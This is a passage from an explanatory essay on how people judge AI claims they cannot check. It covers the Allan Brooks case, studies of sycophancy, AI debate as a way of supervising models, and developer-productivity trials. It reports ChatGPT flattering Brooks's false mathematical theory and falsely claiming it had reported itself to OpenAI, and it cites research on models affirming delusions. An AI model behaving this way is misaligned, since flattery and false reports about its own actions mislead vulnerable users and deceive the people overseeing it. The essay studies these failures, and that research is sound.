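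Brooks also asked four friends, sending them screenshots. They were enthusiastic, but that wasn't a test of his ideas. His older brother told him to snap out of it. Brooks was barely eating and slept badly, so his brother could see that something was wrong without understanding the mathematics. When Brooks told ChatGPT about his brother's reaction, it said that not everyone was ready for such ideas and offered to help him write a simpler version for his brother.

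Most of the experts Brooks contacted never replied. At first this was weak evidence against him, because busy experts ignore most messages from strangers, including some good ones. One cryptography expert sent him some puzzles to crack, which was a much better test than any conversation because Brooks could have seen whether he had the solution without understanding the method. But the expert stopped replying. Later, Brooks wrote to dozens of junior researchers about what he thought was a decoded message from aliens. Their silence bothered him more, because he thought that if the message had been real, surely one of them would have been curious.

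Brooks consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, twice. The first time, it wrote that he would be a modern-day Einstein if chronoarithmics worked. The same could be said of almost any theory of everything, including worthless ones. On May 24 he started a new chat and asked a more neutral question about a hypothetical person who had made such a discovery with ChatGPT. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "approaching 0%" and wrote that the chatbot was more likely mirroring its user's excitement. He spent the next half hour passing messages between the two systems, until ChatGPT wrote that the discoveries were fake.

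A second chatbot, Gemini, helped Brooks, but only when he asked it a better question. It could judge chronoarithmics without finding the flaw in it, by considering how rarely such discoveries turn out to be real and how chatbots behave. Brooks couldn't check Gemini's answer either, but it explained both the experts' silence and his brother's worry, while ChatGPT's account had needed a new excuse for each.

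### A claim that nearly fooled an expert

ChatGPT's confession wasn't reliable either. Brooks demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, and it falsely told him that it had done so and that a person was reviewing the conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood that ChatGPT couldn't report itself, but he told Nolan that ChatGPT was so adamant that he began to wonder whether he was wrong. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT couldn't do this.

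Adler knew far more about ChatGPT than Brooks knew about mathematics, but a confident false claim still made him doubt what he knew. He could settle the question because he had access to people who knew the answer. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI, but according to Adler the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, including advice about personalization settings.

### How common are cases like this?

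Brooks is suing OpenAI, so he has an interest in how people see the case, but the chat log records what he and ChatGPT wrote at the time. OpenAI has called his experience heartbreaking and says that its newer models respond better to users in distress.

A case like this can show how a false belief develops and which checks failed, but not how often this happens, because magazines don't cover conversations in which someone gets a flattering answer and nothing comes of it. Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases by October 2025, and by January 2026 Brooks was overseeing a support group of more than 200 people. Many people who hold a false belief don't know they have anything to report, so these numbers don't establish that such cases are rare among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots.

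*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found the participants through announcements, word of mouth, journalists and a support organization. Since everyone in the sample reported harm, the logs can't show how these people differ from users who had similar conversations and were not harmed.

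*DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the logs of 18 such users. It found that the newer chatbots still behave in ways associated with delusional spirals. But the histories contain replies from the chatbots the users originally talked to, so the results are better evidence of whether a newer one would pull someone out of a spiral than of whether it would start one.

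### One and a half million conversations with Claude

To estimate how common a problem is, researchers need conversations that they didn't choose for being harmful. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude.ai is the consumer chatbot of Anthropic, the AI company where Sharma and McCain work. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations and summarise common patterns.

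A small model first removed conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, on a scale from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. For value judgments, it meant that the user systematically left moral questions to Claude. For actions, it meant that the user handed many decisions in different parts of life over to Claude.

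According to Anthropic's summary of the research, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

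In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude seldom invented facts. More often it agreed too eagerly with the user's existing views, or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. If a woman describes her boyfriend's text messages and Claude tells her he is a narcissist, neither can check this, and Claude has heard only her side. Users typically asked for agreement, got it and built on it, and rarely tested whether Claude was right.

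Sharma and colleagues call most of this "potential" because one can seldom tell from a single conversation what the user did next. But they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in about 5 of every 10,000 conversations. In about 2 of every 10,000, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it.

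### What the logs leave out

The rates are rough. The researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The 1 in 1,300 rate corresponds to about 1,150 conversations. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about 750 of the 1,150 would be false alarms.

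A more basic problem is that a log records what the user and the chatbot wrote, but not whether it was true. A model can recognize that a user probably isn't a prophet, but it will have more trouble recognizing a plausible mistake about tax law, especially one it would make itself. It could also label someone delusional who really is being stalked. The study is therefore informative about extreme beliefs and about users handing over decisions, but it probably misses many ordinary false claims that went unrefuted.

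Only Anthropic has these conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. An article from Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good, though these findings aren't especially flattering. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but users may have changed or become more willing to discuss personal problems.

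### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Users gave below-average ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their own values or judgment. This is partly a result of the method, because expressing regret was one of the signs. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings.

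The likely reason is that people can't mark down an error they haven't noticed. Someone who sends her sister a cold message that Claude drafted may learn within an hour that it was a mistake, because her sister stops speaking to her, but someone who comes to believe that the police are watching her may never get such feedback. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people similarly learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot was right about something its user couldn't check.

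Users may also have liked these conversations for other reasons, such as feeling that somebody was listening. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show what users thought of any particular claim.

### What a chatbot does when you object

A user who can't check a chatbot's answer can still object that it looks wrong. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested how 14 models respond to such objections. Each model answered 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history, and then received scripted objections, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Other objections challenged the model's evidence, its competence or its right to give advice. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 14 models, classified the 32,340 replies, and agreed with a human expert about as often as two human experts agreed with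 each other.

The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in under 2%. The replies were nearly always polite, whatever the models did with the claim. The models praised the user, apologized or otherwise took the user's side in 85% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2%.

A third of replies contained an apology, but 59% of those kept the original claim. Someone who reads "You're absolutely right, I apologise" may think the model has corrected a mistake when it has only repeated its answer. The models apologized more often when the objection was more forceful (42% of the time for the strongest wording and 23% for the mildest).

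About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that dropped its answer because of an objection was usually giving up a correct one. The objections were scripted and didn't depend on whether the answer was right. A real user might object because she knows something, which would give the model a better reason to reconsider.

What can a user learn from the model's reaction? Suppose that a model stands firm on 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that its first answer was right then depends a lot on how good it is at that type of question:

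| First answers that are right | Chance the answer was right if the model stands firm | Chance the answer was right if the model yields |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 99% | 77% |
| 50% | 75% | 13% |

On easy questions, a user who drops an answer whenever this model backs down usually drops a right answer. On hard questions, backing down is a good sign that the answer was wrong, but a quarter of the answers the model defends are also wrong. The user often doesn't know whether her question is easy or hard for the model.

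Models also differ so much that experience with one is a poor guide to how another will behave. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so in 40%. Older models often changed their answers easily when challenged. Alnasser and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Laban and others in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked, "Are you sure?"

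A chatbot can also flatter someone by keeping to its position. When Brooks doubted his theory, ChatGPT defended it, telling him what he hoped to hear. A user who wants a theory to be true may easily mistake this for independent judgment.

Referring the user to someone else is often more helpful than yielding or standing firm. When users objected to a model's health advice, 57% of replies referred them to an outside authority, such as a doctor. The share was 49% for legal advice but only 6% for questions of fact. A referral gives the user an indirect way to check the claim, though it doesn't tell her who is right.

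### Trusting the teacher and asking the machine

Chat logs don't show who else a person could have asked, or why they chose a chatbot. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for about an hour each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems and talked about where they go for help.

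Students trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI but used AI more. Some were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a teacher or didn't want to bother one. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another knew that AI makes mistakes but liked being able to ask it questions without being judged, and admitted to using it more than was probably wise.

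Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on how easy and comfortable it is to use. If so, making students more sceptical of AI may not make them use it less, and letting them ask teachers questions anonymously might be more effective.

Eight students from one field are too few to show how common this pattern is. The students also described how often they turn to AI, not how often they adopt its answers, and a student who rejects half of the answers relies on AI less than her usage suggests. Jones and colleagues provide better evidence that people follow advice they say they distrust. Many of their participants adopted the answer of an adviser that was always wrong, and just afterward participants gave that adviser a low rating.

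Using a source you trust less can be rational. If a teaching assistant is right 95% of the time but not available until Thursday, and a chatbot is right 85% of the time and available now, a student with homework due tomorrow should probably ask the chatbot, though she should be less sure of its answer than she would be of the teaching assistant's.

### Do people trust AI because they distrust people?

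In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 Colombian undergraduates 30 situations and asked whom they would turn to for guidance: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The situations ranged from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone.

The students chose adults most often (35% of the time), followed by AI (28%). They mostly chose AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Although they had reported trusting their peers more than AI, they chose AI more often, presumably because a friend is unlikely to know facts such as when the light bulb was invented.

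Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI. The researchers call this "deferred trust" and suggest that distrust of people leads someone to rely on AI instead. But three of the five options were people, so a student who avoided people had to choose a chatbot or a voice assistant. This would produce some of the association even if distrust of people had no effect on what students thought of AI. The study also measured trust and choices at the same time, so it can't show that either caused the other.

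### What people say in surveys

A representative survey is better than a few interviews or a class of students for finding out how widespread an attitude is. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 people chosen to represent the German population about using AI to give legal advice and settle disputes. They note that earlier representative surveys in Germany and the Netherlands found low approval for AI in the legal system, but that most surveys measure only how risky people think a use is, not why they think so. Their respondents described a wide variety of risks and benefits and weighed them against each other.

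These answers are useful to a government deciding what to allow, but they are weak evidence of how people behave. Someone may tell a pollster that AI shouldn't give legal advice and still ask a chatbot about a letter from her landlord because a lawyer costs too much. As with the students, her opinion of the source is only one of the things that determine whether she uses it.

Another problem with asking people how accurate they find chatbots is that they can report only the mistakes they noticed. If a chatbot gives a woman 100 answers and she catches 2 of the 10 that are wrong, she may honestly say that it is right 98% of the time. The less she knows about the subject, the fewer mistakes she will catch, and the more reliable the chatbot will seem.

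## Methods tested for helping people judge claims they cannot check

Feedback based on the correct answers shows people mistakes they would otherwise miss, and it made participants more careful in several of the experiments described earlier. But people who already have the correct answers have little need for a chatbot, so researchers have also tested methods that don't require known answers. These include having people answer before they see the AI's answer, telling them how confident the AI is, and having two AIs debate in front of them.

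### Answering before the machine does

Doctors and pilots use checklists and required pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. AI researchers call such methods cognitive forcing. A common version hides the AI's answer until the person has given their own, so they can't copy it and they find out whether they disagree.

An AI's answer is less likely to be right when a person has independently reached a different one. People who read the AI's answer first may never learn what they would have said, and so may miss this sign that it could be wrong.

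In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

Forcing methods also don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may be the most likely to copy an answer.

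The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* had to agree on an answer before they saw their two AI systems' suggestions. These suggestions seldom led them to abandon a right answer, and in 5.5% of the cases where neither the team nor the AI was right at first, the team still reached the correct answer. But the tournament can't show how much answering first contributed to these results, because no teams saw the suggestions before answering.

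Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also answered first, and the assistant still talked many of them out of correct answers. Committing to an answer stops people from copying without thinking, but it doesn't help them find the flaw in an argument. *AI Watchdog* adds that nobody seems to have tested cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations.

### Stated confidence and disclosed limits

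If an AI gives one answer with 60% confidence and another with 95%, its user can decide which one to check. This only helps if the answers given with higher confidence are more often right.

When a team and an AI disagreed in the quiz tournament, using the AI's stated confidence to decide between them worked about as well as tossing a coin. For example, one question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The questions were meant to be hard for AI, and the systems used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer systems may do better. Li and Steyvers found in their work with coloured dots that people can learn to correct for a machine's overconfidence, but they need feedback over many rounds.

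Developers can also tell people in advance where a system tends to fail. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 British adults, who each rated 15 predictions by an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the picture that influenced it. Some participants saw example predictions beforehand, and one group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction a lot.

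This warning did not reliably change overall trust in the system once the researchers accounted for differences between the groups, such as how readily people trust AI in general. It did affect ratings of individual predictions, but mainly compared with people who had seen no examples. The warned group didn't differ reliably from the group that saw both kinds of example without the warning, so the examples may have had as much effect as the warning.

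Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They never found out which lesions were melanomas, so they had little to learn from.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people encounter matter more than what they hear beforehand. This result may partly reflect how they measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on the cases that person saw. If everyone rates the AI at 70%, people who happened to see it get 70% right will look better calibrated than people who saw it get 50% right, even if nobody noticed how well it did. The set of cases explained about 30% of the variation in this distance but only 6 or 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves. Participants also didn't have to act on any prediction, so the study provides little evidence about reliance.

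### Explanations and the cost of checking

*AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept incorrect recommendations. Explanations are supposed to let people see whether an answer has good support, but a machine can also explain a wrong answer.

It also describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take you half an hour, but if a machine gives you 83 and 97, you can check them with one multiplication.

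The chatbot's explanation of the canoe question didn't save the woman any work in this way. To check it, she would have had to compare how much water the rock displaces in the canoe and on the bottom, which is the original problem. Otherwise, she could only judge whether the explanation sounded right, and explanations of wrong answers often sound right too.

Making a claim easy to check helps only if people check it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed most of the wrong answers they saw, even though the puzzles took little work to check.

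In the quiz tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often, probably because teams could check those explanations against the question. However, teams tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, while the features associated with correct answers were coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question.

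The dermatologists had a similar problem with CORA's citations, which could be relevant without settling the question. An explanation is most useful when a wrong answer would cause an error in the part that is easy to check.

### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In their method, called AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone. The method relies on the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to expose.

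Debate could help because recognizing a flaw is easier than finding one. The woman with the canoe didn't think of comparing the rock's weight with its volume, but she might well have seen the point if an opposing chatbot had raised it.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question the AI. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues faced roughly this setup.

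Early results on debate were mixed, according to the literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see, and that it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without such a hidden text, judges with a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question on their own. Debate therefore seemed better at giving judges facts they lacked than at helping them with difficult reasoning.

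In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Participants could question two debaters or a single consultant, all of which had reference sources to cite. Their judgments became more accurate after debates but not after consultations.

### What the newest test with human judges found

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments about little-known developments in science and technology. A typical question, on the topic of supersonic aircraft, was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. In the main debate experiment, people chose between two answers, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

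Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but went from 51% to 49% with a single consultant. The consultant was equally likely to argue for the true or the false answer, so it could raise accuracy only if its arguments for the true answer were more persuasive.

The improvement in the debate group overstates the effect of debate, because the group began below the 50% that guessing would give. Of its 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did afterward. If everyone had guessed again, accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

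Two other groups read a debate and then discussed it, one with other people and one with two AI models. After they read the debate, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in the group that talked with people and from 50% to 54% in the group that talked with AI models. Neither change was statistically significant, but all three groups improved, by about 10 percentage points overall. The discussions added little or nothing.

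People's confidence after a debate also gave some indication of whether they were right. People who were at least 75% confident in their answer were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Confidence was a less reliable guide in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, though their questions were unusually misleading.

Asking another AI to judge the debate seems less promising than reading it oneself. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but it didn't reliably help most of the other models, and it lowered one small model's accuracy from 72% to 48%.

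### When the more persuasive side wins

Debate works badly when a side can win for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate between two AIs about a detective story. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants hadn't read the story, and they earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

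In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick. The tricks were speaking at greater length, using jargon, committing logical fallacies and trying to fix an early impression in the judge's mind. They moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick. The researchers kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary padding and jargon may have less effect.

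Participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier. Overall, participants were right only about half the time.

The 30% of participants who correctly identified which side had used a trick were less likely to have sided with that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others). However, participants were asked about the trick after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to accuse the side they have just rejected.

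Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Differences between the stories could partly explain this gap, but focusing on evidence is still sensible when judging any debate, because evidence is often easier to check than an explanation of someone's motive.

These results are consistent with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters helped judges. Skill at finding evidence in a hidden text should help the truthful side more, because there is usually more evidence for the truth, whereas skill at using jargon helps both sides equally. If the judge can't tell good evidence from confident talk, the more persuasive side will tend to win, and debate will be no better than consultancy.

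Debate also gives two answers equal time even when one is much less plausible. Someone who reads a close debate about whether the Earth is flat shouldn't conclude that both answers are equally likely.

### Advice for people who think they have made a discovery

Allan Brooks stopped believing in his new mathematics after he asked Gemini in a fresh chat about a hypothetical person in his position. A few months later, the blog post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) recommended a similar check to anyone who believes they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot's help.

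The post tells readers to give a description of their work to a leading model they haven't discussed it with, preferably from a new account and always with memory turned off. Before they see the answer, they should decide how much weight to give it. The suggested prompt asks for a critical analysis of "the attached project" without saying whose it is. If the idea survives this critique, readers should then work out a specific prediction, register it publicly and run an experiment that could prove them wrong.

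Nobody seems to have tested whether following this advice makes people's beliefs more accurate. But researchers have tested how AI models respond to several of the steps.

**A fresh conversation.** In some of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, Claude praised a user's supposed breakthroughs in 15 to 60 exchanges, and the user went from unsure to certain. A new chat removes that history. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models tend to agree more with a user when given any information about them.

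Turning off memory also matters, because a stored memory can carry an earlier assistant's opinion into a new conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested a model on moral questions using a memory system called Zep. The model sided with the user's mistaken view 25% of the time if an earlier assistant had supported that view, and 16% if the assistant had criticised it.

**No hint of authorship.** Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal choices, such as what to name a cat. When the user said she had already made her choice before asking whether it was the better one, models agreed 24 percentage points more often on average. All but one of the models did this. There is no correct name for a cat, so agreeing wasn't a mistake, but models may respond the same way to a user's theory of gravity.

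Asking a neutral question about a claim seems to help more than hiding who made it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested three models and found that turning users' statements into questions greatly reduced sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced it only slightly, and less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

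Pretending that the idea is somebody else's could even backfire. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, suggested wrong answers to 14 models on factual questions. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points when the suggestion began "we think", and by 16 when it was attributed to an unnamed expert. Attributing it to an expert misled the models more than presenting it as the user's own opinion. So the safest wording is probably a plain question that doesn't attribute the idea to anyone.

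**Asking for a refutation.** Asking a model to find faults makes it less likely to flatter, but it may find faults that aren't there. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models given an aggressively critical prompt rejected, on average, 64% of the research proposals labeled sound in the benchmark. They still rejected 61% of proposals that human reviewers had singled out as especially good.

Suppose the same prompt would make a model reject 95% of unsound proposals, a number invented for illustration. If 100 of 10,000 breakthroughs claimed by amateurs are sound, the model passes 36 sound ones and 495 unsound ones. An idea that passes has a 6.8% chance of being sound, up from 1%, and an idea that fails has a 0.7% chance. Rejection barely changes the odds because the model rejects nearly everything. Passing is much better evidence, but an idea that passes is still probably wrong.

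A user can learn more from the content of a criticism than from its verdict, if she can check the content. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) includes two reviewer mistakes that a layperson would have had trouble spotting. In one, an AI reviewer rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem, citing a real theorem that didn't justify the objection, and the model that had solved the problem changed its answer to 7. In the other, a weaker reviewer declared an answer of 6 correct when the right answer was 133.

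Surviving several such attacks doesn't prove a claim either. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that when a checker fails to break a claim, that shows only that the attacks it tried didn't work, and that the checker will miss an error it shares with whoever proposed the claim.

**Deciding in advance.** The advice to decide beforehand how much the answer will count rests on reasoning alone. In the comments on the post, eggsyntax argues that people can easily dismiss an answer they didn't want if they haven't made this commitment. One commenter seems to have dismissed the post itself this way. The commenter recognized the warning signs and felt crushed but then, in their words, "half-convinced myself that the post did not apply to me" and kept working.

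In the same discussion, eggsyntax said they planned to stop recommending Gemini, the model that had helped Brooks, because it was too ready to flatter people even with the suggested prompt.

**A test that could fail.** The case for this step also rests on reasoning, but the reasoning is strong. A result supports a theory only if that result would be less likely if the theory were false. Steven Nuyts, who describes himself as having no relevant education, writes in *From a Debate with a Black Box* that he ran his arguments past several chatbots because he suspected he had made a mistake about how they reason. He kept asking himself whether he was seeing what he wanted to see. But he doesn't say what reply from a chatbot would have shown he was wrong, so it is hard to tell how much his tests should count.

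Some commenters objected that good science doesn't always start with a hypothesis and an experiment. Darwin, for example, mostly explained what people had already observed. eggsyntax largely agreed but kept the advice simple, because readers who had fooled themselves would assume they were the exception. This is a reasonable choice for a warning, though it may discourage a few people with good ideas.

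The post also exempts pure mathematics from the experimental step, so that step would not have applied to some of what Brooks believed. He could still have tested his claim about breaking encryption with puzzles like the ones the cryptography expert sent him.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it requires of the user | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the machine's answer | Enough knowledge to form a view, and patience | Moderate but mixed; reduced over-reliance in some experiments and failed in another |
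| Stated confidence | Knowing how the machine's confidence relates to its accuracy | Weak without feedback; close to useless when quiz teams and AI disagreed |
| Disclosure of limits | Remembering a warning and applying it to each case | Weak; some effect on ratings, none shown on decisions |
| Explanations | Making the check, which must be easier than solving the problem | Moderate when checking is easy; otherwise they can increase over-reliance |
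| Debate | Reading both sides of a question with two clear answers | Moderate when debaters have facts the judge lacks; weak otherwise, and open to rhetorical tricks |
| Fresh conversation with memory off | A new chat or account | Moderate for how models reply; untested for what users then believe |
| Neutral question with no sign of the user's view | Careful wording | Fairly strong for how models reply; hiding authorship alone does little |
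| Request for refutation | Ability to judge the criticisms | Mixed; models reject many sound ideas and miss some errors |
| Deciding in advance how much an answer will count | Self-discipline | Reasoning only |
| A test that could fail | A precise prediction, time and some skill | Strong reasoning; untested as advice to the public |

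## How to form a belief about what an AI system can do

A man whose mother gets medical letters in Portuguese can ask a chatbot to translate one and have a neighbour check it. His broader belief about whether the chatbot is good at translating medical letters determines how many later letters he checks. People mostly form such beliefs from their own experience with a system, and several studies show how that experience can mislead them.

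### Impressions that carry over from one task to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 American adults find grammatical errors, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures with a simulated AI assistant. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, people decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

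People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. When their final estimate on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was about 3 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted this first estimate. Because people got the tasks in random order, general optimism about AI can't explain the whole pattern.

Biswas and colleagues treat it as irrational to let an impression of an AI from one task carry over at all to an unrelated task, which seems too strict. Someone who sees an AI fail at grammar learns a little about how good the product is, and participants couldn't have known that the researchers had set its accuracy on each task separately. But the impression was misleading in this experiment, and such impressions will also mislead people about real systems that are good at one task and bad at another.

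Within each task, people also changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' theorem required. Suppose someone expects the AI to get 80% of grammar questions right and gives this expectation as much weight as ten earlier answers. If the AI then gets 3 of 10 questions right, their estimate should fall to 11 out of 20, or 55%. If they change it by only half as much, it falls to about 68%.

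Participants had some excuse on the grammar task. It only required judging whether a sentence was correct, so an AI with 30% accuracy did worse than random guessing. Hardly anyone who has used a chatbot to edit an essay would expect that.

These estimates affected what people did, since people who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire started with higher estimates, so knowing more about AI did not make them more cautious at first.

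The experienced players in *AI, Take the Wheel* were also slow to act on an AI's mistakes. In one part of the quiz, their AI teammates could answer without asking them, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One team did so immediately after an AI answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka" and gave its confidence as 90%. But 73% of muting decisions came later than would have been best, and only 9% came at the best time. Some delay was unavoidable, because the best time to mute an AI may be just before its first mistake. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting.

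### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

In these experiments, people saw the correct answer after every round. At work, they usually have to judge an AI's usefulness without that feedback. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, tested how well they do this. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

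Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it. Before they started, they expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%.

She could hardly have noticed the difference, because she never did the same task both ways. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing its output. Perhaps that felt like less work even when it took longer.

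The tools date from the first half of 2025, when the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. People who know a project thoroughly also have less to gain from AI than newcomers do.

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took an estimated 4% less. Either result could be due to chance. METR thought the figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers kept out of the experiment tasks they had become unwilling to do without AI.

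The 19% slowdown is therefore poor evidence about the tools of late 2026. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed may last longer than the slowdown, because developers never see the same task done both with and without AI. But the gap may no longer be 39 points, and people may no longer err in the same direction.

### A proof that a computer can check

Personal experience is little help with claims about systems the public can't use. Three claims Anthropic made in 2026 are about such systems, and outsiders have different evidence for judging each.

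The first is about the invariant subspace problem in mathematics. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. More generally, every linear transformation of ordinary three-dimensional space (a rule for moving points that respects addition and scaling) keeps the points of at least one line through the centre on that line. The problem is whether every bounded linear transformation of a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions, similarly keeps some smaller part of the space, called a closed subspace, within itself. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper in which its model Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a transformation that keeps no such subspace within itself.

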